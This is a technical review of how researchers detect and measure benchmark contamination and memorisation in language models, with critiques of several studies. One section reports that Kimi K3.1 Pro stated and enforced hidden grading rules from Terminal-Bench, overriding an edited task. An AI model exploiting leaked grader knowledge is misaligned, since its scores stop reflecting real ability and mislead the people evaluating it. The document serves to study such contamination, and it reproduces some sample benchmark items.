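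The guarantee also depends on the published order being arbitrary, which is often untrue of real files. Some number their items or place near-duplicates side by side, which makes the published order easier to predict even for a model that has never seen the file. When the researchers ran the test on MMLU's 57 subject files, it flagged 14 of them for models that could not have seen them: GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and a model trained only on biomedical papers. They dropped those files and treated the results from the rest as only suggestive. Those results hinted at mild contamination in Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, with p-values of 0.014 and 0.011. Across four public models and seven other benchmarks, the only striking result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral on the science test ARC-Easy, and even that is borderline given that they ran around 30 tests.

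*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and reached a more worrying conclusion. Several benchmarks, including the reading test XQUAD, had p-values below 0.001 for the instruction-tuned 7B versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. However, XQUAD has about five questions per passage, and a file that keeps them together is not in an arbitrary order, which could cause a false alarm. The base version of Gemma passed, which counts against this explanation, because the order should have caused a false alarm for that model too. A model known not to have seen the test items would have been a better control.

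The test has become harder to apply since 2023 because many commercial services don't provide probabilities for text the user supplies. It also detects only training on the file itself, so it would normally miss a model that trained on the same items in another order or on scattered copies from forums.

### Filling in the blanks

Investigators who see only a model's outputs can hide part of a test item and ask the model to restore it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* used two such tasks to test six models on its 513 MMLU questions. In one, the researchers replaced a wrong answer option with a blank, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the exact text of the missing one. Hiding a wrong option works well because knowing the subject helps a model find the right answer but is little help in guessing which wrong answers the examiner wrote. In the other task,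 they blanked out the longest word in the question.

The models other than DeepSeek-R1 restored 13% to 21% of the wrong options word for word, and 50% to 62% of the missing words. The paper flags a question if the model restores the missing word or at least half the words of the missing option. It flags 72.5% of questions on average and concludes that the models have memorised the vast majority of the sample.

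This conclusion is much too strong. The paper compares the missing-word results with a chance rate of about 0.002%, the rate for picking words at random. But a fluent reader can restore many missing words from context. Someone who has never seen the island puzzle can still fill in "truth" when it says that a knight always tells the ____. Wrong options can be predictable too. After 2, 4 and 8, the fourth option may well be 16. The paper should instead have compared the results with those on fresh questions of the same kind, where any success must come from guessing.

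The figures for DeepSeek-R1 look like the result of a technical fault. The model restored no option or word exactly, yet had the highest rate of partial matches, at 77%. The paper interprets this as a distinctive form of memorisation. But in another of the paper's experiments, the model scored only 29% on ordinary four-option questions, which is barely above guessing and too low to be believable for a strong reasoning model. Perhaps the software parsed the model's replies incorrectly, for example by taking part of its reasoning as the answer.

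### Base models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, uses a stricter approach, in which no part of the target item appears in the prompt. Researchers usually test a base model by giving it a few solved examples and then a question. After answering, the model tends to continue the pattern with further questions and answers, so evaluation software normally cuts it off. For this paper, the researchers removed the cut-off, let the models generate text up to a length limit, and compared the output with the rest of the test set.

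After Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had solved one HumanEval problem, it wrote out the next four problems in the order of the published file, each with its reference solution. One of them contained the original's misspelling "examble". Programming skill doesn't explain how the model could reproduce a typo in a problem that wasn't in its prompt. After one question from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, the same model wrote 15 more, of which 14 matched real test items completely.

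The study counts an item as leaked only if the model writes the full question, all the answer options or other context, and the reference answer in one piece. Matching ignores capitalisation and spacing, but a paraphrase doesn't count, and neither does a correct program that differs from the reference program. The study applied this rule to four base models on 20 benchmarks. The table gives the share of the test set that leaked for seven of these benchmarks.

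| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
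| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

The differences between models matter as much as the highest figures. All four models had the same prompts, so if solved examples were enough for a good model to produce test items by chance, DeepSeek's model should have done so about as often as Baidu's. Instead, DeepSeek's model produced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA or GPQA.

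WinoGrande is an exception, because a model can appear to recite its items without having seen them. The items come in pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that has one sentence in its prompt can often construct the other. All four models "recited" about the same share of the test. Qin and colleagues therefore do not treat these matches as evidence of leakage.

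The method probably misses items a model has seen more often than it flags items the model hasn't. HumanEval+ contains the same questions as HumanEval but can have different reference programs. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, yet only 6.1% of the items counted as leaked, because the programs usually did not match. Counting an item as leaked when only the question matches also raises DeepSeek's HumanEval figure from 9% to 22%. The zeros for MATH-500 don't show that the models never trained on it, because a model can have seen an item too few times to recite it, or can need a different opening to do so. The method also works less well on chat models, which have learned to stop after answering, and many companies release only chat models.

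### Marking every leaked item wrong

The study then asks how much of each model's score rests on leaked items. Its Anti-Hack score takes the model's answers from a normal test run, marks every leaked item wrong, and keeps the total number of items the same:

Anti-Hack score = correct answers on items that did not leak / all items.

On the average of the 20 benchmarks, this reverses the position of ERNIE, which falls from first place to last.

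| Base model | Original average | Anti-Hack average | Average with leaked items dropped (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 84 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 80 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 78 |

The Anti-Hack score penalises leakage harshly. It does not estimate skill, because a model may well be able to solve an item that it can also recite. On HumanEval, 158 of the 164 items leaked from ERNIE. It solved the other six, so its score fell from 100% to 3.7%, the highest it could have scored under the penalty. Given ERNIE's other results, that is implausibly low as an estimate of its skill. The penalty also applies to WinoGrande, where the matches are not evidence of leakage, and that benchmark alone accounts for more than a third of the small losses of DeepSeek and Hy3.

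A milder adjustment is to drop the leaked items and compute accuracy on the rest. The paper doesn't do this, but the last column gives approximate averages calculated from its published figures. On these averages the original ranking holds, with ERNIE still about four points ahead. The reversal therefore depends on counting leaked items as failures, and it doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

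The results also don't show that ERNIE is the strongest model. A model that can recite 85% of the OpenBookQA test set was probably trained on the other 15% too, so the remaining items are probably not a clean test. On GPQA, ERNIE answered 76% of the leaked questions correctly but only 50% of the others, and the other three models scored about 50% on the whole test. This gives some reason to suspect that exposure helped ERNIE, but easier questions may also be easier to recite, so the comparison can't establish how much it helped. The study does establish that ERNIE's training data contained several of these test sets, and that its published scores on them are not scores on unseen items.

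### Hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

A model can also have seen how a test is graded. In Terminal-Bench, an AI agent carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and hidden checks decide whether the result is right. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research published *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, a report on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Qin and colleagues report that the model stated rules from the hidden checks as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did so.

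The comparison with Kimi K3 is informative because the two models are closely related. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes the newer model as a further post-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. If only the newer model has learned a rule, it most likely did so in the additional post-training. It could have learned the rule from the checks themselves, or by practising on the tasks until it learned what the checks reward.

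Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task and another language model as judge. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated at least one apparent hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on 1. The researchers also wrote the start of the models' reasoning so that they would list their instructions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lists then contained hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and Kimi K3's on 6. One of these tasks asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify a range for each voice. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden checks enforce.

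In the normal attempts, the judge counted a rule only if it appeared neither in the instructions nor in anything the model's tools had returned earlier. This matters because a model can also receive answers during a test, for instance when an agent finds a web page with the question and its solution. This is called search-time contamination (*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, 2026). It doesn't show whether the model saw the items in training, and evaluators can reduce it by blocking those pages. When Anthropic blocked them for 11 affected problems in a web-search test of Claude Opus 4.6, the model still solved eight.

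The remaining alternative to recall is guesswork. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that even the older model constantly speculated about a "grader" while working on biology tasks, including when there was none. A model that speculates this much about grading may sometimes guess correctly. It could guess the vocal ranges, for example, because music textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices. But if guessing were the whole explanation, Kimi K3 should also have stated hidden rules fairly often, unless the newer model is much better at guessing.

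The best evidence for recall comes from another part of Schaeffer and Räuker's experiment. They edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept applying the hidden rule. A model that was only guessing what the grader wanted would have had good reason to follow the edited file. Repeating the experiment with rules that set arbitrary values, such as an odd file name or an unusual number of decimal places, would make lucky guesses much less likely.

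## Did seeing the items cause the success?

ERNIE's recitations of HumanEval show that the model trained on the test, but not how many of the problems it would have failed without that training. Measuring the effect of seeing an item requires comparing the model with another that had the same training without that item.

### With the item and without it

That comparison defines counterfactual memorisation. For an item x,

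mem(x) = expected score on x when x is in the training set − expected score on x when it is not.

The scores are expected values because training involves chance. Two runs on the same data can produce models that answer differently, for example because the data came in a different order.

Suppose that models trained with an island puzzle solve it 90% of the time, and models trained without it solve it 30% of the time. The puzzle's counterfactual memorisation is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so about two-thirds of the successes depend on exposure. For a second puzzle, the rates are 90% and 85%, so the difference is only 0.05 and about one success in eighteen depends on exposure. Someone who has only the models trained with both puzzles will see 90% on each, and those models may be able to recite both word for word.

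*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) introduced this comparison for classifiers, which assign labels such as "bird" to images. It also showed that the average difference over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on the training examples and accuracy on new ones. Comparing seen and unseen items of equal difficulty can therefore estimate average memorisation without retraining, but it can't show which items the model memorised.

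In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) adapted the definition to text, measuring a model's performance by the share of tokens it predicts correctly. For each of three datasets of about two million documents, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from about 300, so the same 400 models gave an estimate for every document. Unusual text, such as tables, passages in capitals and mixtures of languages, had the highest memorisation scores, above 0.5. Stock-market notices written from a template scored about 0.04, because removing one notice left many near-copies in the training data.

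Benchmark items can score low for the same reason templates do. If a test item appears on fifty websites, removing one copy will hardly change the model's performance on it, so the item will seem not to have been memorised. Measuring the effect of contamination requires removing every copy, including reworded ones.

### Substitutes for retraining

Zhang and colleagues' models had about 112 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Even at that scale, the method takes a lot of computation if each item needs its own comparison. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) retrained a model of similar size 50 times to cover 50 passages. Each repeat with a new random seed would take another 50 runs, so nobody is likely to do this with a frontier model.

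Their substitute uses only the finished model. It splits a training passage into an opening p and a continuation s, and computes

P(s given p) / P(s).

The ratio's numerator is the probability that the model continues p with s, and its denominator is the average probability of s after thousands of openings drawn at random from the training data. A passage counts as memorised if the numerator is high enough for the model to reproduce the text fairly often and the ratio exceeds a threshold set with continuations known to be easy to predict. The ratio was 3 for a passage ending "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" and 1,560 for one ending "Corsair Gold AX850", the name of a computer power supply.

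On the 50 passages, the ratio correlated with counterfactual memorisation at 0.71. Tiwari and colleagues then applied the metric to the largest models in two older open families, OPT and Llama. Between 55% and 90% of the passages that a simple reproduction test would label memorised had statistically common continuations. Larger models reproduced more training text, but a smaller share of it counted as memorised.

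The metric is good at filtering out common phrases, which is what it was designed for, but it doesn't involve retraining, so it can't directly show what the model would do without the passage. This matters a great deal for test items, because the metric can't distinguish a memorised answer from one the model worked out. "Ada is a knight and Ben is a knave" is a likely continuation of the island puzzle and a very unlikely continuation of a random web page, so the ratio will be high in both cases. Retraining without the passage would distinguish them, since a model that worked out the answer would still get it right.

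Another substitute is to change a prompt in small ways that a person would ignore and measure how sharply performance falls. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learned or Memorized?* with eight code models on 19 benchmarks and called the result a "memorization advantage". They concede that a sharp fall may also reflect gaps in the model's knowledge, so it does not by itself show memorisation, despite the measure's name.

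### Planting test items at different doses

Researchers who train their own models can control exposure. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and divided them into groups with the same mix of benchmarks. They kept one group out of the training data and included the others, repeating each a different number of times. Because the groups are alike, the difference in a single model's accuracy between an included group and the excluded one estimates the average effect of exposure.

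| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy on excluded questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added about 6 points for the smallest model and 15 for the largest. But these models trained on only about 20 tokens per parameter, far fewer than most recent models use, and more training on other text weakens the effect. When the smallest model trained on 15 times as much text, even 12 copies spread through it made no measurable difference.

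Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, extended the design to models with up to 8 billion parameters. They randomly assigned each test item between 0 and 256 copies in the training data, and trained a clean twin of each main model without any of the planted text. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks. Planting some items mostly didn't help with the others. On items with no copies, the contaminated models did about as well as their clean twins, apart from small gains on two benchmarks and worse results on WinoGrande, where items come in pairs with opposite answers. They did especially badly on items whose partner had been planted, presumably because they gave the remembered answer.

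Written solutions are harder to memorise than multiple-choice answers because the model must reproduce a long sequence exactly. If it has a 99% chance of getting each token of a 400-token solution right, its chance of reproducing the whole solution is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on data containing from 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Up to 10 copies had little effect on the number of problems solved, but at about 100 copies performance jumped to near its ceiling. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

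The figure of 100 copies should not be applied to commercial models. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters and trained on about 7 billion tokens, so 100 copies of the test made up roughly 2% of its training text. In *Hubble*, all the planted text made up at most 0.08%.

*Memory Dial*, in which stronger memorisation left accuracy on unseen items stable, keeps the number of copies fixed. For each of five benchmarks, the researchers planted 50 items and kept 950 out of training. The dial is a number α between 0 and 1 in the training objective:

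loss = (1 − α) × standard loss + α × sharpened loss.

The sharpened loss penalises low confidence in the right token more heavily, which mainly helps the model on text it sees repeatedly. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased accuracy on planted items by about 21 points on average in the largest model (27 billion parameters) and 10 in the smallest (82 million). On the ARC-Easy items kept out of training, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 43.6% to 43.1%.

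The consistency of these results is more persuasive than any single result. Each of the 50 planted items is worth two points, and the smallest of the 30 increases was only about three points. The planted items were also in the training data at α = 0, so the experiment measures the effect of memorising them more strongly and provides less evidence about the effect of seeing them at all.

### Does the effect last?

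A model that benefited from a test item early in training may have lost the benefit by the end. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, came close to measuring counterfactual memorisation exactly for single passages. In eight sets of matched runs, they trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch with or without a 194-token passage in one batch. The matched runs were identical until that batch, about 2% of the way through training. Two of the passages were ordinary prose. Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of these two assigned its tokens about 4% more probability on average than models that had seen the other. The difference appeared for both passages in all eight sets.

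By the end of training, the study could no longer detect a difference for either passage. For one passage this is reasonable evidence of forgetting, because the test could have detected an effect smaller than the original one. For the other, the smallest effect the test could reliably detect was nearly twice the original, so the null result is weak evidence of forgetting. The study took 32 training runs in total.

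The advantage from seeing a question repeatedly can also fade. Bordt and colleagues planted questions in a short stretch of a small model's training and then continued with fresh text. After five times as much text as the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the advantage was gone even for questions planted 144 times. They also planted four benchmarks, with four copies of each question, in the training of a partly trained OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. This raised accuracy by 17 points on average, but continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. The fading seems to depend on fresh text, since some of the advantage remained when a small model instead cycled through the same 100 million tokens.

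Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step. The direct contribution of an early update shrinks with them, by a factor of

1 − learning rate × weight decay

per step. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, 37% of the contribution remains after 100,000 steps and under 1% after 500,000. On this basis, Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data by the end. This is an extrapolation, since early updates also influence later ones indirectly. In their small-scale tests, though, forgetting was faster than the calculation predicts.

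How much a model retains of leaked items therefore depends heavily on when in training the leak occurs. In *Hubble*, 1-billion-parameter models trained on the planted text only in the first quarter of training had not retained it by the end, while those trained on it only in the last quarter memorised more than models trained on it throughout. If the items leaked in post-training, as is suspected for Kimi K3.1 Pro, little training follows that could make the model forget them.

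The effect of seeing test items may persist even after it fades from the scores. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining four small models on 25 billion tokens, with or without five copies of two test sets, GSM8K and the coding benchmark MBPP, near the start. The contaminated models' advantage rose and then shrank to about zero, but it returned after post-training on clean practice problems, at between 2 and about 4 points in most cases. Contaminated models trained to imitate worked solutions had an advantage only on the contaminated tests, while those trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, also had one on related tests.

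These gaps are small given the size of the tests. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so the paper's method gives a margin of error of three or four points for a difference between two models, and that doesn't include variation between training runs. The gaps are more convincing together than individually. By contrast, Schaeffer and colleagues found that in models that had trained on more than ten copies of MATH, imitating solutions to the separate practice problems made the test solutions less predictable. The two results may be compatible, because the amounts of exposure and the measures differ, but they make it hard to predict how post-training will change the effect of an earlier leak.

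### A language with a known limit

With ordinary text, nobody knows how well a model could predict a sentence from general knowledge alone, so there is no fixed level of prediction above which the model must be relying on memory. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, created such a level by inventing a language with 60 words in six categories of ten. Every string contains one word from each of categories A, B, C, D and E, in that order, with a word from category U at the beginning or the end.

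Ten choices for each of six words and two positions for U make 2 × 10⁶ possible strings, all equally likely. A model that knows the rules perfectly, but has no idea which strings were in its training data, should give each one a probability of one in two million. In bits, where each additional bit means half the probability, that is

log₂(2 × 10⁶) ≈ 20.93.

A model that assigns equal probability to all 60 words needs 6 × log₂ 60 ≈ 35.44 bits per string. Learning the rules is enough to reduce this to 20.93 bits. If a model averages fewer than 20.93 bits on its training strings, it must have stored information about which strings those were.

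The training data contained 1,000,000 strings, half of all those possible. A model that had memorised exactly this set would need log₂(10⁶) ≈ 19.93 bits per string. Because the set is half of the possible strings, memorisation can improve the average by at most one bit, compared with 14.5 bits for learning the rules.

Early in training, three small models improved on familiar and held-out strings together, with both approaching 20.93 bits. The smallest model stayed near that limit. The two larger ones later passed it on familiar strings and became worse on held-out ones, most strongly in the largest model. The pattern recurred in three repetitions of the experiment. This is evidence against the theory that models first memorise as much as they can and begin to generalise only when they run out of capacity.

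The later decline may be less relevant to commercial models, because these small models trained on the same million strings about 128 times. The method also can't be applied directly to a real benchmark, because nobody can calculate the limit for one.

### When skill depends on memory

In the artificial language, memorisation eventually grew while generalisation declined. In *Memory Dial*, memorisation grew while generalisation stayed the same, and in Xie and colleagues' knights-and-knaves experiments both grew. Feldman offers a reason why the two sometimes have to grow together.

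Consider a classifier that learns to recognise birds from 50,000 photographs. Many combinations of species, pose and lighting occur only once. Some of these are flukes that will almost never recur, but others will turn up in about one in 50,000 future photographs. From a single example, the learning algorithm can't tell which kind it has. Memorising a fluke does little harm if its label is correct, whereas ignoring a rare but recurring case causes errors later. The best policy is therefore to memorise both. Formally,

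expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong,

where τ depends on how common the rare cases are. Feldman works through an example with 50,000 kinds of case, in which the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 training examples, about 17% are one-offs. An algorithm that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best achievable, which is about 15%.

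The argument applies when the label of a rare example can't be worked out from the other examples. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments with images and with language support it, but that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the idea by arguing that a model can combine memorised rare examples to handle new cases.

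High counterfactual memorisation therefore does not by itself indicate poor learning. Memorising the bird photograph is useful because similar birds will appear again. Memorising a test answer is useful in the same way only if it helps the model answer other questions, which it rarely did in *Hubble*.

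## Does performance hold when familiar problems are changed?

Outsiders can change a test item so that a remembered answer would be wrong, then see whether a commercial model still succeeds. They don't need to retrain the model without the item, which they can't do, or have access to its training data or the probabilities it assigns to text. But the change can also make the problem harder, so a lower score may not be due to memorisation.

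### One problem, changed four ways

The first question in the GSM8K test set is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day. Baidu's ERNIE base model could reproduce most of this test set from memory, so a model's answer of 18 may well be memorised. The table shows four invented changes to the problem, each of which makes 18 the wrong answer.

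| What changes | Altered problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | Omar's hens lay 23 eggs. He eats 5, bakes with 6 and sells the rest for $3 each. | $36 |
| A requirement | Janet sells eggs only in full boxes of six, still at $2 an egg. | $12 |
| A rule | All numbers in Janet's problem, including the answer, are in base 9. | 17 |
| The setting | A relay receives 20 messages a minute, deletes 4, stores 5 and forwards each of the rest to 3 stations. How many does it send? | 33 |

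In base 9, the numeral 16 means one nine and six ones, or fifteen. Janet then has eight eggs left to sell, worth sixteen dollars, which is written 17.

A model that has stored only the answer will fail when the numbers change, but one that has stored the steps (subtract twice, then multiply) will still succeed. If only the names change, the stored answer still works, because 18 remains correct. The requirement about full boxes makes the stored steps fail too, since they give $18 when Janet can sell only six of her nine eggs. Base 9 tests whether the model's arithmetic depends on the usual notation, and the relay tests whether the model recognises the same structure without the eggs and the market.

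A model's wrong answer can also help show which mistake it made. Suppose a tester puts Omar's problem into base 9, so that the right answer is 33. A model that still calculates in base 10 will give 36, while one that recites Janet's answer will give 18. With Janet's own numbers in base 9, both mistakes give 18, so the tester can't tell them apart.

Earlier language models did worse in two studies that changed familiar problems. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models familiar tasks under altered rules, including addition in base 9, and the models did much worse than under the usual rules. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated many versions of each. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did, and adding an irrelevant remark, such as one about the size of some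 eggs, could lower them much further.

Those models are now obsolete, and the best current models rarely fail elementary text problems. A recent benchmark, described below, found that most of their remaining errors on easy questions involve images. Developers can also use the published templates to generate unlimited practice problems, so a high score on *GSM-Symbolic* today may partly reflect training on that format. The more informative recent tests therefore alter harder problems.

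*Break-The-Chain* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) reworded coding problems without changing their answers, for example by wrapping them in a story or adding irrelevant constraints. A memorised solution would still be correct, so a failure shows only that the wording affects the model's performance. The original wording may have cued a memorised solution, or the story may have distracted the model.

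### Coding tasks with new requirements

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 coding tasks. One change requires lowercase filenames. The reference solutions and the tests change to match, so an agent that submits a solution to the original task should fail.

The tasks come from DeepSWE, a benchmark by the company Datacurve. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, DeepSWE has 113 tasks set in 91 open-source software projects. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never contributed them to the projects, which limits contamination. But anyone can still train on the tasks, or on close imitations of them, after their release.

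*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication with two models. Each model had four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one.

| Tasks solved | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Altered version | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop | 13.3 points | 15.8 points |

The paper suggests that frontier models may overfit to specific benchmarks. The drops are probably too large to be chance, but added difficulty could explain them just as well, because an extra requirement gives a model another way to fail. If a competent agent missed the new requirement one time in six, with no memorisation involved, DeepSeek's score would fall from 75.8% to about 63%, and Kimi's from 83.8% to about 70%. These figures are close to the observed ones.

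The two drops are similar in size. This could be because the altered tasks are harder for every model, or because both developers trained on similar material. The 2.5-point gap between the drops is much too small to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro depends more on familiarity than DeepSeek's model does. Even if every attempt were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 6 points.

The replication compares only pass rates, but the failed attempts would provide better evidence. An agent that keeps the original filenames despite the new requirement may be following a remembered solution, whereas one that adopts lowercase names and then breaks something else has adapted and made an ordinary mistake. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed a hidden Terminal-Bench rule that the edited task contradicted. This is stronger evidence of recall than a 16-point drop, because extra difficulty would not normally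 lead a model back to that particular rule.

### Chess positions that nobody has studied

In chess, a tester can change how familiar a problem is while the rules stay the same. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used this in a study from January 2026, which they later extended with newer models. They gave each model 500 positions in each of three categories and asked for the best move:

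- **Well-known positions** had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, so the training data very likely covered them.
- **Random-play positions** came from ten random legal moves by each side from the start of a game. None was in the database, though many features of a normal game remained.
- **Scattered positions** had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Many could hardly arise in a real game.

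A chess engine, a program far stronger than any human player, measured how much each move worsened the player's position. The loss is measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value. A move that loses less than 10 centipawns is about as good as the engine's own choice, while one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and gave every illegal move that maximum.

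| Model and setting | Well-known | Random-play | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | about 51 | about 493 | about 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | about 72 | 299 |

(The approximate figures follow from the averages and percentage changes in the paper.)

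Every model played worse as the positions became less familiar, but scattered positions may also be harder to play well. Even Leela Chess Zero, a specialised engine that learned only from games against itself, lost an average of 4 centipawns in its best category and 54 in its worst. It is an imperfect control, because games against itself would also have given it little practice with scattered pieces. Still, its results suggest that a lack of human games to remember doesn't explain all of the language models' decline.

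Pleiss and colleagues therefore put more weight on illegal moves. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who has learned them should not break them more often on an unusual board. Gemini's share of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in well-known positions to 8.2% and then 51.6% as the positions became less familiar, and Claude Opus's rose from 2.2% to 17.0% and then 72.0%. Claude's figures are harder to interpret because 14.4% of its answers used invalid notation, compared with about 0.5% of Gemini's. The study counts these answers as illegal moves, so they could account for nearly half of Claude's total. The general pattern held when the researchers used a second notation that the models had also supplied.

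Legality can also be harder to check on a scattered board. In a well-known opening, the model can play a legal move from memory. In a scattered position, it has to work out from a line of text where every piece stands and whether the king is in check. Testing people on the same scattered positions would show how much this matters. The study didn't do this, though it cites evidence that human players don't break the rules more often in unfamiliar positions.

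Moving GPT-5 from minimal to moderate reasoning cut its average loss by 77% in well-known positions, 85% in random-play positions and 65% in scattered ones. It also reduced illegal moves in all three categories. The paper nonetheless suggests that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. Its evidence is that the loss in scattered positions was 16 times the loss in well-known ones with minimal reasoning and 25 times with moderate reasoning, and that each 1,000 tokens of reasoning brought a smaller percentage improvement in unfamiliar positions.

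Neither reason is convincing. The ratio grew because the loss in well-known positions fell almost to zero. The largest absolute improvement, nearly 550 centipawns, was in the scattered positions. The gain per token is the total gain divided by the number of tokens used, and GPT-5 used about five times as many tokens on scattered positions as on well-known ones, as one would expect of any player who thinks longer about harder problems. The largest percentage gain was in positions absent from the database, which counts against the view that reasoning mostly helps with retrieval.

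The study's claim that progress on unfamiliar positions is slowing also depends on excluding results from models that reason more. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the loss in scattered positions fell by only 6% when GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, but by about two-thirds when it used moderate reasoning. The results are good evidence that models from early 2026 depended heavily on familiar positions when answering with little or no reasoning, but much weaker evidence about what a model can do when it has time to work through a position.

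### Right once or right every time?

Some tests require a model to solve several versions of the same problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three versions that change its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

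The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Much of this drop of about 11 points would occur even if the changes to the questions had no effect.

Take an invented model that has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever its wording, and makes its mistakes at random. Its chance of giving four correct answers in a row is

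0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885,

or 88.5%. Now take another invented model that always gives the same answer to the same question. In 88% of families it gets all four versions right, and in the other 12% it always fails on exactly one version. Its single-try accuracy is 1 − 0.12/4, which is also 97%, and it gets all four versions right in 88% of families.

These models have almost identical scores, but one is inconsistent and the other is sensitive to how a question is put. Asking each question four times in the same form would tell them apart. The inconsistent model would get four out of four in 88.5% of cases, and the sensitive model in 97%. The difference between success on four repeats and success on four variants therefore measures sensitivity to the changes, while a score that requires both kinds of consistency combines the two faults.

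The combined score may be what matters to someone who wants to rely on a model, but it is weak evidence about memorisation. The exam's makers chose seed questions partly because a frontier model's failure on them would be surprising, and did not look for questions that models had seen in training. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A model that misreads the colour of a letter in a neon sign has probably not been misled by a memorised answer.

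### Separating memory from difficulty

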